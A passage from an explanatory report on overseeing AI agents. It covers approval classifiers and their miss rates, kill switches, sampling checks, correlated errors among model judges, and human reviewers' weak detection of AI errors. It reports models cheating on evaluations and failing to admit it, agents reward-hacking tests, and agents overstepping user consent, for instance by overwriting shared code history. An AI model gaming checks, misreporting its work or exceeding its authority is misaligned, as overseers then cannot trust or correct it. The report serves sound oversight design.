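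The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations so that a persuasive rationalisation can't sway the decision. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower second pass, in which the classifier reasons before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to turn to a person.

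Anthropic tested the March 2026 version on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions and 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass prevents most needless blocks but makes the check noticeably less safe. An agent that takes 250 actions would be needlessly blocked about once with both passes, and about 21 times with the first pass alone. An organisation that fears a bad action much more than a needless stop might reasonably prefer the first pass alone. With only 52 cases, the true share of misses could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

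In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. It also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. The classifier also does not detect some harms. Auto mode allowed both of the commands with hidden effects in *Shall We Approve?*, because each was exactly what the user had requested.

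Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August, after the study of 1,053 testers, the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. This fits the study, which measured typical approvers facing a stream of prompts. It remains unknown how auto mode would compare with a careful engineer who gets three prompts a day and has a real database to protect.

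### When people write the rules and a model applies them

The manufacturer's £5,000 limit is also a rule that people wrote and software applies, and it takes no authority away from the finance team, who can predict what it will do with any invoice. An automated approver, by contrast, has to judge what a person wanted, such as whether "clean up old branches" covers branches that colleagues share, and that person may learn of the judgment only afterwards. Most of auto mode's known mistakes concern consent.

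The vendor also writes many of the rules. A deployer can tell auto mode which systems count as its own, what to block and what to except, starting from more than twenty default rules. Anthropic writes the instructions for interpreting actions and recognising authorisation, which are the same for every customer. Auto mode also sets aside any broad permissions that users granted earlier, since those would let commands skip the check. That is probably wise, but it means the vendor's rule overrides the user's until someone switches the mode off.

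Surapani and colleagues say the purpose of an authorisation system is to let a person delegate a bounded task, see what the agent did with that authority, intervene while it works and contest the result. An automated approver helps with delegation, but it doesn't ensure that anyone looks at the record. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

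In Aghion and Tirole's terms, people keep the formal authority, and the model gains real authority over individual actions. This works well when the alternative is a manager who signs three hundred drafts an hour, since that manager already has little real authority, but it works badly for the few actions that someone would have considered carefully before deciding. A deployer can let the model handle routine actions and reserve a short list of others for people. It should then describe the routine actions as automated, not as subject to human approval.

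### Interrupting a running agent

Being able to interrupt an agent doesn't slow it down until someone does so, which makes this control attractive for long tasks. It works only if someone is watching, the agent can pause, and the error unfolds slowly enough to catch. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that users of 5 of 30 agents could not easily intervene once a task was under way. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so nobody could have interrupted it in time.

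People interrupt more as they gain experience, and they also approve less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Meanwhile, interruptions rose from 5% of turns among newer users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from starting until it stops. The median lasts about 45 seconds.)

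Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users direct their attention better. A newcomer who approves each action has little need to interrupt, whereas an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which supports this view. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, though it also has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

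The same numbers could also mean that users became less vigilant. Fully automatic approval doubled, while interruptions rose by only four percentage points, and users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses how small that increase was. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted to take over. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who grant more autonomy make up for it elsewhere. Those developers approved more actions without reading them and used no more safeguards than other developers.

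Anthropic's data can't settle this, because a count of interruptions doesn't show how many harmful actions went through. The company notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings steer beginners towards approving actions one by one. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it. Both readings may be partly right. Experienced users probably get better at noticing, as an agent works, that it is heading the wrong way, but become less likely to catch a single harmful command.

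Data from outside Anthropic suggests that people make many of their corrections after the agent has acted. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that, in real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they were working, but objected to the result after roughly 46% of prompts. Users can still have code fixed at that point, but they can't undo actions such as sending an email. *SWE-chat* also found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic had found that the agent asked more often than users interrupted. Until someone explains this difference, a deployer shouldn't rely on the agent to ask.

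Interruption is of little use for the refund agent. The retailer would have to pay someone to watch refunds day and night, and most of them would be correct.

### A full stop

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can stop any job on its research systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job receives an identifier, which it must present whenever it requests output from a model. The software running the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, the job's requests are refused and its output ends within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

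OpenAI put the check where the model runs because researchers constantly write and change their own code, whereas every job has to request its output through the same few channels. A deployer can apply the same reasoning. The manufacturer's halt button should cut off the bank connection that all transfers use, so that the button works even if the agent's own software is faulty. Control Room also refuses every request if the service breaks down. This is inconvenient for researchers but safer than the approval queue in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, which let requests through when it failed.

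CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. The delay before that order can be much longer, as an incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and there was confusion about whether it should stop at all. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

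The refund agent processes less than one claim in 35 seconds, about 34 in two and a half hours, and about a thousand in the three days that staff might take to notice a fault. The retailer would therefore gain far more from noticing faults sooner and deciding in advance who may order a stop than from a faster switch. It can time the whole sequence only by running a drill. A stop also does not reverse what the agent has already done, such as paying refunds. At OpenAI, the underlying program may keep running after a halt, although it gets no further output from the model.

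Stopping everything is also disruptive, and people who know this may hesitate to do it. A false alarm at a laboratory can interrupt an expensive experiment, and OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room or how many of the halts were mistaken. Monitoring costs money too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for OpenAI's safety monitoring at about 20% during development. The retailer can make its own stop less disruptive by letting new claims wait in a queue for staff, so that a stop delays some refunds but loses no claims.

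## Designing checks on what the system produces

The $200 limit keeps the refund agent away from large claims, but the 198 wrong small refunds a month all fall below it. The retailer has to check the settlements themselves to catch these errors. It must decide what counts as correct, who or what makes the comparison, which settlements to check and how closely, and what happens when one fails.

### What counts as correct

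A check should compare what happened with what the organisation wanted. Zhu and Cai contrast this with asking the model that did the work whether it believes it succeeded. They want the evidence to cover success, compliance with policy and important side effects. For a refund, the evidence should show that the right customer received the right amount, that the policy allowed it, and that the agent changed nothing else, such as the customer's address.

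A model's account of its own work is poor evidence for any of these. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). All five cheated, either by breaking a stated rule or taking a shortcut the task did not allow. When AISI asked them about it, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone, and a refund is a very different task from a hacking exercise. But the retailer can check the bank record, so it has no reason to rely on the agent's word.

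### Tests and proofs

A test is a program that compares an output with a fixed expectation. The retailer could write one to check that the order exists, the refund doesn't exceed the price paid and the warehouse has logged the return. The test takes very little computing power to run, so the retailer can use it on every claim. But it catches only the faults its author thought of. If the warehouse log records only that a parcel arrived, for example, the test would pass a refund for a coat that came back damaged.

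AI systems can also learn to pass a test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often agents do this across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model tested, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Models from several other companies had rates of 10% or more. Gray Swan notes that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day, so even a low rate leads to many instances. A deployer should therefore keep its tests where the agent cannot edit them, and have someone read a few of the outputs that pass.

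A proof covers more than a test because it establishes that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, not just those someone tried. A separate program can check each step of the proof. The weak point is the specification, which, as Li and colleagues note, may differ from what people intended. The retailer might prove that its payment software never refunds more than the order total, but the software could still send refunds to the wrong customer. A proof also can't show whether the customer returned the coat.

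### When a second model checks the first

Many outputs, such as summaries and replies to complaints, are too varied for a fixed test. Organisations increasingly have another AI model judge these outputs, or several models vote on them. A vote is much less reliable than it appears if the models make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. Each had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that *k* models are worth is roughly

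*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they always err together. Kohli found a correlation of 0.391, which makes nine models worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But the nine models were also worth only about two independent votes on a separate task, in which they chose the better of two answers.

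Newer and more accurate models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each picked the better answer 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Together, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Buying the second model from another vendor did not help much in these tests, since frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models from Google did.

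Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models, with a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models also made more mistakes, and the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different companies.

A second model is a more useful check when it has information that the first one lacked. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) took true statements, changed a number or a name in some of them, and asked three small models which were true. All three accepted the same false statement more often than they would have if their errors were independent, about 3 times as often when a number had been changed and 18 times as often when a name had. An organisation that calls in a person only when its models disagree would miss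 these cases.

When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference text, the models never unanimously accepted a false statement. This is a best case, because the references were correct by design. With references from a simple keyword search, the models still accepted fewer false statements but also rejected more true ones. For refunds, the reference would be the warehouse log.

A checking model can also read the reasoning that an agent writes out as it works. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

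### Which outputs to check

| | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Every output | Whether each output met the standard | Errors that the standard leaves out |
| A random sample | The error rate across all outputs, within a margin | Which of the unchecked outputs are wrong |
| Cases chosen by risk | Errors where they are most likely or most costly | The error rate among everything else |

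The retailer should check every claim if it can connect a program to the warehouse log. If a person has to look up each return, checking all 9,900 small claims would cost $14,850 a month, more than the $9,900 that the errors cost.

A random sample of 300 would cost $450. It would contain about six of the month's 198 errors, and reviewers who catch 70% would find about four of them. That would recover around $200 in bad refunds, less than the sample costs, so the retailer's reason for paying for it is to learn how often the agent goes wrong.

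Choosing which claims to check by risk finds more errors than choosing at random, for the same effort. Suppose small claims with a missing order number or a brand-new account make up a tenth of all small claims but contain half of the errors. Checking these 990 claims would cost $1,485 and catch about 69 errors, worth roughly $3,500. Checking 990 small claims at random would catch about 14.

Checking only the risky claims can make an agent look worse than it is. One in ten of those claims is wrong, five times the true rate for small claims, so a manager who saw only that figure might shut down an agent that is doing tolerably well. Such a check would also miss any new kind of error among claims that look safe, which is worse. A retailer that selects claims by risk should therefore also check a small random sample of the rest.

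### What a clean sample supports

Suppose staff draw 300 small claims at random, check each one and find nothing wrong. The agent's error rate could still be above zero, because a sample can miss errors by luck. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that *n* random claims contain no errors is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

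(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small rates, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*. With 300 clean claims, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1% or more, 300 sampled claims would all be clean less than one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the retailer would need about 3,000 clean claims.

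The rule applies only when the sample contains no errors. A single error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. An agent that gets 2% of small claims wrong would produce a clean sample of 300 only about once in 400 times. The rule also doesn't account for how serious each error is, and an error rate just under 1% would still mean almost a hundred wrong refunds a month.

A sample of claims supports no conclusion about the rest if it isn't random. Staff might take the first 300 claims of the month, before a new policy took effect, or skip those whose warehouse record is hard to find, which are probably wrong more often than the rest. Even a random sample of last month's claims supports no conclusion about next month's if the vendor updates the model in between. Li and colleagues warn that the right answers can also change while the inputs look the same, for example if the retailer cuts its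 return period from 60 days to 30.

A sample looks cleaner than it is when reviewers miss errors. If they catch a share *d* of errors, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*dn*). At the 70% assumed for the retailer, finding no errors in 300 claims gives a limit of 1.4%, and it would take 429 claims to bring that back to 1%. If reviewers caught only one error in seven, the limit for 300 claims would be 7%. This correction assumes that every error is equally likely to be caught. If reviewers cannot recognise one kind of error at all, as with the two coats, a larger sample won't reveal it.

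AISI faced the same problem in its cheating tests, where an automated monitor did much of the counting. AISI estimated how many cases the monitor missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had already identified, and it treats the monitor's totals as a lower bound.

The same formula helps decide how closely to check, because *d* and *n* count equally. A reviewer who examines 300 claims carefully and catches 90% of errors can support an error rate under 1.1%, while one who skims 900 in the same time and catches 20% can support only a rate under 1.7%. Skimming would be the better use of time only if it caught more than 30% of errors.

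### Review by risk in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence on matching review to risk comes from a trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

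In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software was set to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of examinations. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, including the radiologists' workload.

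| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists (interim analysis) | 46,345 | 83,231 |

Radiologists in the AI group found a larger share of the cancers, with no more false alarms, and in the interim analysis they did 44% fewer readings. The trial's main outcome was the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings. This rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. It therefore shows that the lighter workload did not make this outcome much worse, but not that the outcome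 improved.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from sorting by risk. Radiologists in the AI group saw the risk scores and, for about the riskiest 30% of examinations, marks on suspicious areas. The marks might have raised detection even if two people had still read every examination. All the reading was done at one hospital unit with one AI system. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

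In the trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the software decided which ones got a second reading. The trial therefore does not support a plan in which nobody looks at low-risk cases. It also depended on a very good risk score. Lång and colleagues report that in earlier studies, examinations that scored 10 contained 87–90% of the cancers found at screening. The retailer can test whether its own warning signs are nearly as good by applying them to a random set of past claims that staff have already checked against the log.

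### Spacing checks along a long task

One check before payment is enough for a refund, which takes only a few steps. A coding agent may work through a hundred rounds of editing and testing, and an error in the fifth round can spoil all the work that follows, so its work needs checking along the way. Li and colleagues derive a rule for how far apart these checks can be.

Suppose each step is correct with probability at least *p*, provided that all the earlier ones were. Then a stretch of *L* steps is entirely correct with probability at least *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*ᴸ. The organisation chooses *τ*, the probability it wants that a stretch is wholly correct before anyone checks it, and requires *p*ᴸ ≥ *τ*. Taking logarithms gives *L* ln *p* ≥ ln *τ*. Since ln *p* is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the longest permissible stretch is

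*L* = ⌊ln *τ* / ln *p*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

With *p* = 0.95 and *τ* = 0.5, the formula gives 13.5, so someone should check at least every 13 steps. With *p* = 0.99 and *τ* = 0.9, it gives 10.5, or at least every 10 steps. The more reliable agent needs slightly more frequent checks because the organisation accepts errors in fewer than one in ten of the stretches that reach the reviewer, rather than in nearly half.

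The rule treats *p* as known, but in practice it seldom is. If the agent's steps are 98% reliable rather than 99%, the right interval is 5 steps. A deployer that kept checking every 10 steps could expect only 82% of stretches to be correct, instead of the 90% it had planned for. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting the 99% figure takes about 300 error-free steps, sampled at random from the deployer's own tasks. Li and colleagues say that *p* has to be validated in each deployment. They also cite experiments in which some models made more errors per step after earlier errors, so a figure measured on short, error-free runs may overstate reliability later in a long run.

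The spacing formula also leaves out how good the checks are. Li and colleagues account for this separately with *q*, the probability that a check finds and corrects an error before work continues. For 100 steps at *p* = 0.95, with a check every 13 steps and *q* = 0.99, the chance that at least one check lets an error through is at most 3.8%. If *q* is 0.7, the detection rate assumed for the retailer's reviewers, that upper limit rises to 72%. An organisation with mediocre reviewers would gain more by helping them catch and correct more errors than by adjusting the interval between checks.

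In the same example, the upper limit for a single check at the end is lower, at 1%, because the reviewer has only one chance to miss something. Li and colleagues caution that these upper limits can't be used to rank the two schedules. A 99% success rate is also much less plausible for a reviewer who has to untangle a hundred steps of faulty work than for one who has to review 13. Irreversible actions still need their own check beforehand, whichever step they fall on.

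### When a check fails

If staff find a wrong settlement before the money goes out, they can hold the claim and pass it to someone who can see the evidence and change the decision. Sending it back to the agent with only a request to reconsider is risky. Li and colleagues cite research in which models that were asked to reconsider changed correct answers into wrong ones, and they note that human reviewers sometimes do the same. The retailer should tell the agent what is wrong, for example that the log shows no return. It should also count how often its checks turn a good decision into a bad one, as well as how often they correct a mistake.

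An organisation also has to decide which decisions a check can reverse. In Zhou and Lin's design, the second check can overturn an acceptance but never a rejection, because accepting a false statement is the error they most want to prevent. A retailer that copied this would catch undeserved refunds, but customers who were wrongly refused a refund could only complain.

An error in a random sample calls for a wider response, since each error found in a sample of 300 represents about 33 among the month's small claims. Staff should look for the cause, then search the unchecked claims for others that share it. They should also decide in advance how many errors are too many, or they will be tempted to explain away a bad month. At the usual 2% error rate, reviewers who catch 70% of errors would report about four in a sample of 300. They would report ten or more by chance in only about one month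 in a hundred, so ten is a sensible threshold for pausing the agent and investigating.

That threshold would pick up a serious breakdown quickly, but not a gradual decline. If the error rate doubled to 4%, reviewers would report ten or more errors in only about a third of months. The retailer could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, or draw a larger sample. It could also add up results over several months, which would detect the change but take longer.

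The check can also fail. If the warehouse log goes offline, claims should wait until it returns, for the same reason that OpenAI's Control Room blocks every request when it breaks down.

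## How well people catch AI errors

The retailer's plans so far assume that reviewers catch 70% of the agent's errors. Professionals in experiments have often caught a much smaller share. They also reject some correct outputs. An organisation has to count missed errors and wrong rejections separately, because a reviewer can always make fewer of one by making more of the other, for example by rejecting everything so that no error gets through.

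### Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both effects in 46 doctors working in dermatology, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The doctors recorded an answer, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

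Doctors who were wrong switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when the assistant gave it, and doctors who were right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the assistant was wrong. Both kinds of mistake therefore happened in about a third of the cases where they could, but the assistant was right far more often than it was wrong. As a result, doctors kept a wrong answer despite right advice 61 times, while they changed a right answer to a wrong one 23 times, 17 of them after wrong advice. Had they always followed the assistant, they would have been right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, about five points more than they achieved using their own judgment. If all wrong answers do equal harm, a hospital that worried only about doctors trusting AI too much would have overlooked the larger problem of doctors rejecting good advice.

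In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of ratings that were four points off but only 29% of those two points off. Catching an error rarely led them to act on it. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right.

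When errors are rare, a 10% false-alarm rate can mean that most of the decisions reviewers dispute are correct. If the retailer's reviewers performed like these experts on all 9,900 small claims, they would catch 87 of the 198 wrong settlements and dispute about 970 correct ones. A reviewer who finds that eleven out of twelve doubts are unfounded may well stop raising them.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors on replying to patients' messages, a task many already do with AI. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. One draft treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug, and five of the 20 doctors noticed the mistake. Even so, 90% of the doctors said they trusted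 the AI's performance.

The doctors in the experiment were not replying to real patients, which may have made them less careful. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that, in practice, 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts. That limits how many errors reach patients, but people presumably choose drafts that look fine, and the faulty drafts in the experiment also looked fine.

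Experienced people catch more AI errors, but they still miss many. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

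People reviewing AI output sometimes do well. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists using AI corrected a wrong diagnosis in 9.1% of 5,264 readings and lost accuracy in only 0.6%. Both figures are shares of all readings, including those where the AI was right, so the 0.6% doesn't measure how often pathologists rejected the AI's errors. If the AI was seldom wrong, they had few chances to be misled.

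*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. I expect this is close to the best case for human review, because errors were so common that nobody could trust a draft, and a clinician can compare the note with a conversation they took part in. Even so, omissions were especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page.

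### When overriding the system helps

A reviewer who overrides an AI system may replace a right answer with a wrong one, so more overrides don't necessarily mean better oversight. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

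Most of those experiments used older systems, but trials with language models show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it first or as a second opinion, but the doctors still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

Managers' overrides have made results worse in ordinary business too. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a scored job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations got workers who left sooner. Those managers could meet the applicants and so had information the test lacked, but it evidently didn't improve their choices.

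Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than the managers. The staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child maltreatment to investigate, and a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could consult the caller's allegations and the county's records, which gave them independent evidence bearing directly on the error, whereas the managers apparently had only an impression to go on.

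### Why errors get past reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) separates errors of commission from errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person accepts something false, as when a doctor approves the wrong drug name. In an error of omission, the person fails to notice something the machine missed, such as a warning about a blood clot.

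Effort partly explains why people leave AI errors uncorrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Automation bias also varies between groups. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate was 3.9% among cadets at the US Military Academy and 9.0% among the general public, but the two groups differ in too many ways to show that the cadets' training explains the gap.

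Persuasive evidence can also make reviewers less accurate. When Chanda and colleagues' doctors had the right answer and the assistant had the wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the assistant's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source did. The doctors were checking the sources, as reviewers are usually told to do, but the assistant had picked those sources. A deployer should not treat citations supplied by the system as an outside reference.

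People pay even less attention when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. They may be right, but four of the 18 drafts were faulty. That is 22%, about eleven times the error rate the retailer assumes for small claims. Either attention fades long before errors become rare, or something else explains most of the misses.

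Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) tests the idea more directly. In its experiment, 181 recruiters judged job applications using AI recommendations of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, and judged them less accurately, than those with the worse AI. Upgrading to a more accurate AI can therefore lower the detection rate, so the retailer should measure it again after each upgrade.

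#### Whether overseeing AI weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an AI agent gradually weakens a person's ability to catch its errors. Catching an error takes knowledge of the task, an awareness of what the system is doing and the habit of asking for evidence. People keep these abilities by using them, and someone who approves an agent's work all day uses them less than someone who does the work. As the agent improves, the overseer gets less practice, and the few cases that still need a person are the hardest ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983.

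The most striking evidence for loss of skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% after they began using it for other patients. The study was observational, so a change in the patients might explain some of the drop. The doctors were also using AI as an assistant, not supervising an agent.

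There is less direct evidence about agents, and it mostly concerns attention. For example, Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI. The participants often failed to examine an agent's work properly and didn't realise it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes developers who treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

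Some of the direct evidence is more encouraging. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites designed to trick users. With supervision, the tricks were less likely to work in 14 of 16 tasks, often because people stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This strategy is cautious but leaves work undone. Eight participants also said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed some of the actions.

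None of these studies tracks the same overseers of agents for months to see whether they catch fewer errors. Mitchell and colleagues infer this decline from older automation and from AI assistants. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The reply is reasonable, but it shows only that overseeing agents is harder, and people might still get better at it.

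### Why a careful person may not check

Fatigue and bias are only part of the reason reviewers miss AI errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that a worker who understands the situation perfectly may still choose not to check, because checking takes the worker's effort, while most of the harm from an error falls on the employer.

In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. Two abilities matter. Efficiency, *β*, determines how cheaply the worker does the task by hand, at a cost of 5(1 − *β*). Checking ability, *α*, determines how much the worker finds for a given effort. A worker who puts in effort *s*, between 0 and 1, pays a cost of *s* and detects an AI error with probability

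1 − 1/(1 + 2*αs*).

In the example, both abilities range from 0 to 1. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time at no cost. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, while failure loses them 6 and 12 respectively. The employer also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort.

Take a worker with an efficiency of 0.5, for whom doing the task by hand costs 2.5. The worker's payoff from doing so is

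8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0,

and the payoff from delegating without a check is

8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1.

The worker gains 1.1 by delegating. The same sums for the employer give 6.75 and 4.9, a loss of 1.85.

Checking is worthwhile for the worker only if it finds enough errors. Each AI error the worker detects is a chance to redo the task, which is worth 8 (14 × 0.75 − 2.5). The AI errs 35% of the time, and the first small amount of effort finds errors at a rate of 2*α* per unit. The worker therefore starts checking only if 0.35 × 2*α* × 8 exceeds 1, the cost of a unit of effort, so *α* must be above about 0.18.

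| What the worker does | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates without checking (*α* below 0.18) | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks (*α* = 0.25) | 3.17 | 5.81 |
| Delegates and checks (*α* = 0.5) | 3.55 | 7.34 |

In the third row, a worker with an ability of 0.25 does check, but too lightly to make up for the AI's lower accuracy. The employer is better off than under the old arrangement only when *α* is above about 0.37.

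The model also provides a reason, unrelated to boredom, for the effect of rare errors. If the AI were right more than about 94% of the time, no worker of this efficiency would check, however skilled, because there would be too few errors to justify the effort. At 95% accuracy, the employer would get a high payoff of 12.7 from unchecked delegation, but would still gain from checks by any worker with an *α* above 0.16.

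#### What changing the incentives would do

Suppose the employer can see how much effort a worker puts into checking and pays 0.2 per unit for it. The threshold for checking falls from 0.18 to about 0.14, so a worker with an *α* of 0.16 would now check. But that worker would find only about 6% of the AI's errors, and the employer's payoff would rise only from 4.9 to 5.17. Paying for visible effort also gives workers a reason to open documents without reading them.

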